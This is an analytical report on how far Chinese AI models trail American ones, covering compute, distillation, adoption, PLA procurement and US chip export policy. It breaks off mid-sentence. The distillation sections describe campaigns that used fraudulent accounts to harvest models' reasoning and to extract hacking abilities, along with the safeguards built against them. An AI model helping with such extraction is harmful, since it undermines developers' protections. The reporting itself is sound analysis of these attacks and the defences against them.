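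Better methods shorten the lag further, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same result. A Chinese developer with the compute that Americans had 20 months ago can apply today's methods to it. In one of Stanford's examples, a model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 got comparable results on several benchmarks because its developers selected its training data better.

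The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would produce a lead of about 13 months without distillation, according to Heffernan. If the lead in years is log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth), the estimate implies that hardware and methods together improve about 13-fold a year. A sevenfold advantage would then produce a lead of about nine months, and each doubling of the advantage would add a little over three months.

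This calculation assumes that Chinese developers learn new methods as quickly as American ones. Liang estimated in 2024 that they needed four times as much compute for the same result. If that were still true, the sevenfold gap would amount to a 28-fold one and the lag would be nearly 16 months, longer than any recent estimate. McGuire thinks Chinese laboratories have largely kept up with improvements in efficiency.

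A Chinese developer could also partly compensate for China's smaller supply of compute by devoting most of its own chips to one flagship model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* shows that much American compute isn't used for any frontier model. DeepSeek may have concentrated its chips this way with V4, which it could not offer to most customers. But China's chips are also spread among many companies, and Lin said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute at Alibaba. According to one estimate in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. Concentration is therefore probably the weakest of these explanations.

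Following is also cheaper than leading. Developers who know that an approach works can skip many of the failed experiments that came before it, and some can train their models on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. The Institute for Progress estimated that distillation cuts the 13-month lead about in half, to 6.5 months. These savings help a follower stay close, but they shrink as it catches up and would do little to help it overtake the leader.

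The rental rule will test how much compute matters. By the same arithmetic, losing half its compute would set a developer back a little over three months, and losing three-quarters would set it back six or seven. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that he expects the gap to widen in the near term, although the move to Chinese chips could eventually make China's developers less vulnerable to American restrictions.

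## Evidence that Chinese models learned from American ones

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation halves the American lead, assuming that Chinese developers train on American models' answers on a large scale. American companies have suspected this since early 2025, and Chinese researchers have described some of this training in their papers. It is much harder to tell how far the practice has improved Chinese models.

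### How distillation works and when it is allowed

To distil a model, a developer sends questions to a stronger model, keeps the useful answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described doing this on a small scale. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the 10,750 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further. Reuters found the paper while reviewing more than 300 Chinese documents for a report that NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

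A teacher model's written reasoning is more useful for training a student model than its final answers, because it shows the student how to reach them. In a post quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic called transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data for this purpose. A teacher can also grade the student's work during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and its developer trains it to repeat whatever scored well.

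American developers also use distillation. They use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models, and Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company xAI, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks a trade-secret claim would be hard to win, since anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. It thinks the case would be different if distillers obtained a model's full private reasoning, which Anthropic has since accused several Chinese companies of extracting. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies had lobbied their government instead of suing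 because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

A developer that relies on a rival's answers will struggle to get ahead, because a model trained only to imitate another learns only what that model can already do. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in an April 2026 memo that abilities acquired this way might not last as American defences improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

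The limit is weaker when a developer combines distillation with other methods. Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing a program that runs correctly, can make a student model better than its teacher. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some benchmarks in August 2026, which would be surprising if Z.ai had only copied.

### What American companies and agencies allege

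OpenAI investigated DeepSeek soon after R1 came out. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested outputs from OpenAI's models.

The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) linked about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic had matched account records to the companies' infrastructure and, in Moonshot's case, to the public profiles of senior staff.

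Anthropic described these records without publishing them, so outsiders cannot check the match. The MiniMax case is the most detailed. Anthropic caught the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training, and found that the timing fitted the company's public plans. MiniMax also moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Ordinary customers switch to new models too, so the quick switch is weaker evidence than the fit with MiniMax's public plans.

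On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They also said DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data, but they did not estimate that cost.

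The agencies may have secret evidence, but their public case has weaknesses. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those two American models came out after that period and more than six months after R1. The agencies may have meant later updates such as V3.1, but they don't say so. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. They also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central to the companies' work, but a company can want data badly enough to run such a campaign without the data helping it much.

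Two days later Anthropic published larger counts, which Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reported in detail. The table also converts them into tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. That range comes from Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects, who had applied it to Anthropic's February figures.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Rough number of tokens |
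|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 230 to 575 billion |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 120 to 300 billion |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 3.4 million | June and July | 34 to 85 billion |

These counts cover only Claude, and only the activity that Anthropic noticed and could attribute. Some of the exchanges may also have had little to do with training. Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers, which Moonshot allegedly did about 300,000 times in ten days. If so, some people judged Kimi by answers that came from Claude. This could not have affected tests on downloaded models, such as CAISI's tests of V4 and GLM-5.2.

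OpenAI later linked a campaign involving its models, which began in July, to people associated with Moonshot. The Information then reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an October update of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*.

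The documents that Reuters reviewed are less dramatic but easier to verify, because Chinese researchers wrote them. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. Reuters had earlier found that Chinese military researchers also trained systems on the outputs of American models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). These papers show that Chinese researchers do train on American models' outputs and are fairly open about it, but they mostly concern small models and narrow tasks.

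### How China and its companies replied

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Chinese officials were more accommodating when US Commerce Department officials raised the matter privately in Chengdu in July 2026. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing concrete.

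The companies have said little. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Moonshot denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance, telling China's National Business Daily in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times. Both explanations could be true, since a company can improve its architecture and also train on Claude's answers.

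One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection for training begins. They probably asked because at least some of them were unsure whether their own conduct counted as ordinary use.

### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

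Lambert takes the second view. In August he argued in Interconnects that distillation was not the major factor in GLM-5.3, which Z.ai built on the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai attributed the improvement entirely to more post-training, in which a developer teaches a finished base model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. It had used more practice environments, more varied tasks and more compute. Lambert pointed out that a company cannot distil those environments or the systems that run them. He also credited Z.ai's skilled staff and a growing market in which American data companies sell training environments to Chinese developers. He thought the largest factor was probably how quickly Z.ai releases its models. It does so within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months.

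His argument shows that Z.ai did substantial work of its own, but it doesn't rule out a large contribution from American models. Post-training is also where distilled data is most useful. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that distillers also use Claude to generate practice tasks. The US agencies say that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026).

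Billions of tokens is not much data in this field. Lambert worked on Olmo 3, an open American model whose post-training data included a 20-billion-token set that a developer could build from a teacher model's answers. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he estimated that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly MiniMax's, which he thought could meaningfully improve a model. With the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total less than 4 billion tokens, or a fifth of the Olmo set.

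Lambert also warned that volume is a crude measure, because researchers have often found that a teacher model's answers make a student model worse. Anthropic's counts support him. In the February figures, MiniMax used Claude far more than DeepSeek did, yet DeepSeek had the better-known models. In the September figures, Alibaba had more than 40 times as many exchanges as Z.ai, but in August Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was one of China's two best models and none of Alibaba's was. The comparison suggests that a company's own skill determines how much it gets out of the data. It doesn't prove that distillation matters little, because Z.ai might have chosen its questions better, taken more from OpenAI or escaped notice more often.

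Two estimates put the effect in months. The Institute for Progress estimates a halving of a 13-month lead. DeepSeek staff reportedly thought that a complete block could widen the gap from 3–6 months to 9. The Information got this from a single source, and the South Korean broadcaster SBS relayed it in *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*. The nine-month figure in Tom's Hardware draws on the same reporting, so it is not a third estimate.

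By these estimates, distillation shortens the gap by three to six and a half months, and Chinese models would be nine to 13 months behind without it. In 2023, Chinese researchers put the gap at two years or more. If they were right, most of the narrowing since then has had other causes, and the US official's claim is too strong. But if the gap in 2023 was only 18 months, the low end of Ding's range, then by the Institute's figures distillation accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing. DeepSeek's estimate may also understate the total effect, because blocking distillation now would not remove what its models have already learned.

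### Separating copying from original work

The clearest test would be to train the same model twice, once with American outputs and once without, and compare the two. Chinese companies have teams that experiment with distillation, according to SBS. They could therefore run this test, but they would have little reason to publish the results.

If Chinese developers depend on the outputs of American models, their own models should be weakest at abilities they could not copy. The evidence on hacking fits this. UK AISI and CAISI found some of the largest gaps there, and Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos, its strongest model for cybersecurity. Anthropic also reported that Z.ai had tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, found them too well protected and turned to the older Opus 4.6. But access to American outputs was evidently not enough to close the gap in programming.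 DeepSeek's V4 did much worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, even though programming was one of the main abilities that distillers targeted.

Open-weight models might also contain traces of any American models whose outputs they were trained on. A researcher at a Chinese company told The Information that GPT-6 and the Claude Fable models seem to favour certain natural but statistically unusual words, which could act as a fingerprint. If a Chinese model favoured the same words, outsiders would have good evidence that its developer had trained it on those models' outputs, but they still wouldn't know how much this had helped.

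### Progress since American companies strengthened their defences

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers extracted by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic cannot count the extraction it fails to detect, so the true reduction may be smaller. But employees of Chinese AI companies, including one researcher who said "We're finished," also told The Information that it was becoming almost impossible to get the best American models' full reasoning.

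There are early signs that the safeguards are slowing Chinese developers. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that they had slowed its development, and another source partly blamed them for the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Moonshot has responded by distilling models from Google and Meta, so losing access to one or two companies' models is not the complete block that DeepSeek's staff considered. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 in late November, building it on an existing model about a quarter of the size planned for GLM-5.5.

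Test scores cannot yet confirm a slowdown. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 11 days after Anthropic's announcement and had reportedly already benefited from GPT-6 Astra, so its score reflects the period before the defences took full effect. The next flagship models from Moonshot and Z.ai will be more informative, but the November rule on rented chips could also slow both companies. Losing half its compute could set a developer back by about three months, roughly the same as the lower estimate for losing distillation.

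Comparing companies may help separate the two causes. Moonshot depends heavily on overseas chips, while DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's. If Moonshot falls back and DeepSeek doesn't, the rental rule is the more likely cause. If both fall back about equally, the loss of American outputs becomes a better explanation, although DeepSeek's change of hardware could also slow it down.

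## Records of commercial and military use

A lag of some months might matter little if China makes wider use of the models it has. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve many industries and services, and are not aiming for AGI. Qian describes how people in Washington use this idea to argue that China's strengths lie elsewhere and that an American slowdown would give away the United States' only advantage, its strength at the frontier.

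China's State Council aims, in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Evidence of current use comes from downloads, traffic, sales and surveys, each of which covers a different part of the market.

### Downloads of open-weight models

Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. By March 2026, the Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and the American ones had 723 million.

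Alibaba accounts for the whole of that lead. Its Qwen models had 942 million downloads, while all other Chinese developers together had about 208 million, less than a third of the American total. In February 2026, six of Qwen's small models had as many downloads as OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than any frontier model.

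Download counts also don't measure how widely a model is used. Hugging Face counts a download whenever a computer requests a model's files. An automated testing system that fetches a model every hour would add 24 downloads a day, even if nobody used the model, while a bank that fetched it once and offered it to thousands of staff would add one.

China's share of model downloads on Hugging Face depends heavily on which models are counted. It is 56% in Lambert and Brand's data and 41% for the past year in Hugging Face (2026). A Stanford analysis covered in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* gave China 17.1% and the United States 15.8% for the year to August 2025. About half of all downloads on the site are of models from individuals or groups with no clear home country, so including them lowers both countries' shares.

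Some download comparisons count different platforms for different companies. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, compared 3 billion downloads for Alibaba with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. But Alibaba's total included platforms besides Hugging Face, such as China's ModelScope, while the American totals covered only Hugging Face. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, gives Qwen about 2 billion downloads on Hugging Face alone, which is still nearly five times Google's total.

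Derivatives, the models that developers make by adapting an existing one, are better evidence of use because somebody had to do the adapting. Constellation Research (2026) cites a Hugging Face count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 2.6 times as many as Meta's models have. Lambert and Brand, however, set download targets for models by size and found that two large American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had 17 to 20 times their target, while the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 missed theirs.

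All these figures leave out the best American models, which are closed, so they show that China leads in open-weight models but not whether it leads in overall use of AI.

### Developer traffic, prices and revenue

OpenRouter's records cover closed models too. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) analysed a year of these records and found that Chinese models had led in traffic almost every day since about 19 March 2026, reaching nearly two-thirds of the total in July. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Chinese models handled roughly 60% of the tokens US companies used on the platform that month, up from less than 10% a year earlier.

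Some reports can make the lead look bigger than it is. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Chinese models processed 111 trillion tokens and American models 19 trillion in the week to 22 November. But those totals cover only the nine most-used models. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens that week, so about 80 trillion went to other models, whose nationality Yicai did not report. China's share was at least 53%, but it may have been well below the 85% that the two totals imply.

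Most AI use does not pass through OpenRouter, including direct purchases from OpenAI and everyday chats with ChatGPT or Doubao. JDN noticed that OpenAI had never ranked first on the platform, probably because most of its customers buy directly from OpenAI. Developers who use a service built for switching between models are also more likely than most to switch for a lower price.

Chinese models cost much less than American ones. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* quotes an OpenRouter employee as saying that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less. The American startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said the switch saved millions. City News Service's *Shanghai AI Models Surge in Global Popularity* (2026) reports that in March 2026 MiniMax charged about 30 cents per million input tokens for its M2.5 model,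 compared with about $5 for some leading American models. Free Chinese models explain little of the growth, since JDN calculated that they made up only 10% of OpenRouter's traffic.

*Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted an analyst who thought price alone did not explain the rankings. He pointed out that DeepSeek had topped them in October despite raising the prices of its flagship models in mid-August. But the model that put it there, V4.1 Flash, came out in September, so its popularity doesn't show that customers accepted the increase.

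Anthropic accounted for about 12% of the tokens on OpenRouter but roughly half of the spending, Fortune (2026) reported. Its customers therefore paid about seven times as much per token as everyone else, presumably because they thought Claude was worth it for harder work.

The gap in total revenue is even larger. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. The Business Times reported that Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the Chinese industry could remain unprofitable until 2030 because of a price war in a market with more than 1,100 language models. Revenue understates the use of Chinese models, since anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer. But developers need income to buy compute, so use that earns them little doesn't help them much in building the next model.

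### Surveys of people and businesses

By December 2025, 602 million people in China had used generative AI in the previous six months, more than the population of the United States. China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026) reports a lower rate of use in China (42.8%) than in the United States (54.6%). Part of the gap arises because the Chinese figure is a share of the whole population, while the American figure is a share of working-age adults.

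Surveys of companies vary even more with the method. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports a figure of 69% from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia at about the same time. The Census Bureau's figures are also hard to compare over time because, as Federal Reserve researchers (2026) note, the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services until November 2025 and now asks about any business function. Someone could make China look far ahead by comparing a high Chinese figure from one survey with the low American figure from another.

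Surveys that use the same questions in several countries are more useful. In 2024 the software company SAS surveyed 1,600 companies and found that 83% of the Chinese ones used generative AI, compared with 65% of the American ones. But only 19% of the Chinese companies had fully implemented it, compared with 24% of the American ones, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Companies Lead World in AI Adoption Rate*. In October 2026 the accounting firm KPMG reported that 81% of Chinese companies had deployed AI agents in their IT departments. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), which cites the survey, gives a worldwide figure of 69% but no American one. Chinese companies seem quick to try AI, but these surveys don't show that they use it more deeply.

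The most dramatic Chinese statistic is also the least reliable. The research firm IDC found that AI use among Chinese industrial companies rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. China Innovation Watch said such a jump deserved scrutiny and noted that China's planning agency was already quoting the figure in August 2025, with a third of the year left.

Many companies have gained little from AI so far. Almost half of 205 executives in China said returns were below expectations, according to Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026). China Daily (2025) reported that only 9% of Chinese companies were seeing significant improvements in productivity, revenue and profitability. The survey of Western executives also found small effects on productivity. Chinese companies' results therefore do not yet show China winning through adoption.

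China's reputation in AI is stronger than this record. In October 2026 the International Chamber of Commerce published a survey of 352 chambers in 113 countries. 50% of the chambers thought China led in developing and applying AI, and 38% thought the United States did. Even in North America, 49% chose China and 31% chose the United States, according to World Journal's *全球商會調查：中國AI競賽超美國 49%北美商會也認同* (2026).

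### Robots

China's lead is clearest in factories, where it installs industrial robots at nearly nine times the American rate. But many industrial robots repeat programmed movements and need no modern AI. China also has far more factory workers than the United States, so the difference in robots per worker is smaller.

RAND looked for AI more directly by classifying 1,181 Chinese and American companies that develop it. Zhou (2026) summarises the results in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*. Chinese developers were more concentrated in robotics, autonomous driving, manufacturing, transport and energy, and American ones in software, healthcare, scientific research and cybersecurity. This shows where companies are trying to sell AI, but not how many robots use it or how well those robots work. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in August 2026 that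 robotics was approaching a "ChatGPT moment", which would depend on software breakthroughs that had not yet happened.

Wide industrial use could eventually improve Chinese AI. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that China's open models reinforce its industrial dominance. RAND similarly warned that companies operating more robots and vehicles could collect more data from the physical world. Such data would help most with AI for robots and vehicles. Factory sensor readings are unlikely to make a model much better at programming or hacking, and China's general-purpose models have not clearly become less far behind.

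### What China's armed forces ask to buy

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, warn that America's lead in frontier models does not guarantee that its armed forces will deploy AI better than China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The three researchers, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected more than 9,000 unclassified, AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They translated the requests with a language model and read a large subset themselves.

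The PLA's requests cover most of what a modern military does. They include software to help commanders choose targets, sensors to find ships and submarines, and tools for making and detecting deepfakes. One was for a system to control more than 80 drones or other aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles.

Most of the projects were small, many had deadlines of three to six months, and CSET found no requests for major weapons systems. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was testing many prototypes without expecting much from each. They could not tell whether any request produced a system that worked or that soldiers now use. The notices are no longer online, and the researchers withheld references to individual documents because they were sensitive, so others cannot easily check their interpretation.

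Contract awards are a step closer to use than requests are. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, only 338 of which won more than one. The awards and the 9,000 requests may not concern the same projects, so their ratio is not a success rate.

The PLA also buys commercial AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes PLA requests for language models from leading Chinese developers, DJI drones and Unitree robot dogs. Some requests named DeepSeek's models. This is weak evidence against a secret military model far ahead of the public ones, since units with access to such a model would have less need for DeepSeek's. But a classified programme would not advertise for suppliers,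 so these notices cannot show what it has.

Chinese military writers are often frank about the PLA's weaknesses. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that Chinese defence experts expected technical problems to limit what the PLA could gain from AI. Probasco and colleagues add that Chinese scholars often mention the difficulty of keeping networks secure in peace and war. An older CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning*, suggested that the PLA might respond to weak networks by putting AI directly on vehicles and weapons, so that they could operate with less outside help. The PLA also lacks confidence in its officers' judgement, which is one reason it wants software to support their decisions. These writers have little reason to invent weaknesses for foreign readers, though they may stress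 them to win funding.

### Does China lead in military AI?

The U.S. Department of Defense published its latest annual report on China's forces, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), on 23 December 2025. The report described Beijing as catching up with the United States in generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that it also found chip restrictions had constrained China's AI industry, though smuggling had probably given DeepSeek and Huawei American chips for projects with possible military uses. Erickson's *Latest Pentagon Report* (2026) highlighted progress across China's military despite purges of its leaders and investigations in the defence industry.

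These findings show China catching up, which means it is still behind, so they do not support the claim that it already leads, let alone Chaillan's 2021 remark that the contest was as good as over. They do not prove that the US leads in military AI either, because generative AI is only one part of it. The Pentagon has a motive to emphasise Chinese progress, since it writes the report for Congress, which sets its budget. This makes it more significant that the report does not describe a Chinese lead in generative AI. CSET's researchers are also promoting a policy, and cite the PLA's requests for American chips as a reason not to relax export controls.

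A proper comparison would show which AI systems each military has in service and how well they work under attack. The United States has the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders make decisions, but CSET has no data on how well the PLA's equivalents perform. China displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft at a parade in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade showed that China has built the vehicles, but not whether they can find a target while an enemy is jamming their communications.

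## How claims about China entered US export policy

Since October 2022 the US government has repeatedly changed its rules on which AI chips China can have, sometimes tightening them and sometimes relaxing them. Officials have said that both kinds of change protect the American lead.

### The first controls, 2022 to 2024

The October 2022 controls had two aims. The first was to keep advanced chips away from China's armed forces and security services. When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rules a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it said it had restricted exports that would advance China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts". The second aim, Sullivan's, was to keep as large a lead as possible. Under the first aim, any advanced chip that reaches the Chinese army does harm, whoever is ahead, but under the second, an official can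 approve a sale if the United States gains more from it than China does.

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules by designing the H800, a chip for China that stayed just within the limits. The October 2023 revision stopped those sales and also restricted exports to other countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that this wording did not clearly cover a Chinese company that only rented time on the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2023, in a statement quoted in Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*, that it was concerned about rentals undermining the controls and was still considering what to do.

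In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and tightened its rules on chip production. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the aims were to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry. By then the government was treating advanced Chinese AI as a danger in itself, not only because it might improve weapons and surveillance systems.

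### The diffusion rule and its repeal

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last week in office. The rule would have required licences for chip sales to many more countries. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the government would have reviewed sales with a presumption of approval until a country reached its allocation, and refused sales after that.

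Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries was one of the main reasons for the rule. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion among chip analysts, Dylan Patel described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies, and that this was roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. This argument was about China's access to chips and did not depend on DeepSeek's R1, which came out five days after the rule.

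In May 2025, the day before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The American AI industry had asked for this. The rule had also left Israel, Iceland and much of the European Union outside the group of countries that could buy freely. People could oppose it on those grounds without holding any view about Chinese AI.

But the repeal also removed the one rule that might have limited China's use of rented chips abroad. The Institute for Progress estimated that these chips were supplying about 24% of China's AI compute by autumn 2026, according to *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Mint.

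### Selling the H20 and the H200

After the 2023 rules stopped sales of the H800, Nvidia made a weaker chip for China, the H20. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the administration reversed its position and promised the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

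Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also described it as part of a trade deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets. Huang had lobbied Trump personally. Chinese AI can't have changed much in three months, so a new assessment of it is unlikely to have caused the reversal.

Trade talks also affected a September 2025 rule that extended US export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. After Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule for a year from 10 November. It has since extended the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*.

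On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip, which has more than six times the H20's computing speed. The chips would first pass through the United States, where they would be tested and the government would collect a 25% tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review. The bureau wrote in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that the change was necessary to ensure the "national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI.

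The conditions on H200 sales show how officials reconciled them with the goal of keeping a US lead. Nvidia could send China at most half as many H200s as it had shipped to customers in the United States. It also had to certify that the exports would not delay American orders or take factory capacity from newer chips. Officials used the goal of a lead to argue for the sales, reasoning that China could have more chips as long as the United States had many more.

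The rule excluded military users, but critics doubted that officials had checked carefully. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal powers to publish the licence figures (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Between December and May, the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips that companies had sought to ship. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips. McGuire called that share "astonishing" (Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*).

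Few of the chips seem to have reached their buyers. About ten companies had clearance by May but had received nothing, and in July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Beijing was holding up H200s in Hong Kong in November, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping them to China.

### The suspension of Mythos and Fable 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly applied export controls to AI models. On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. He wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could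 not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

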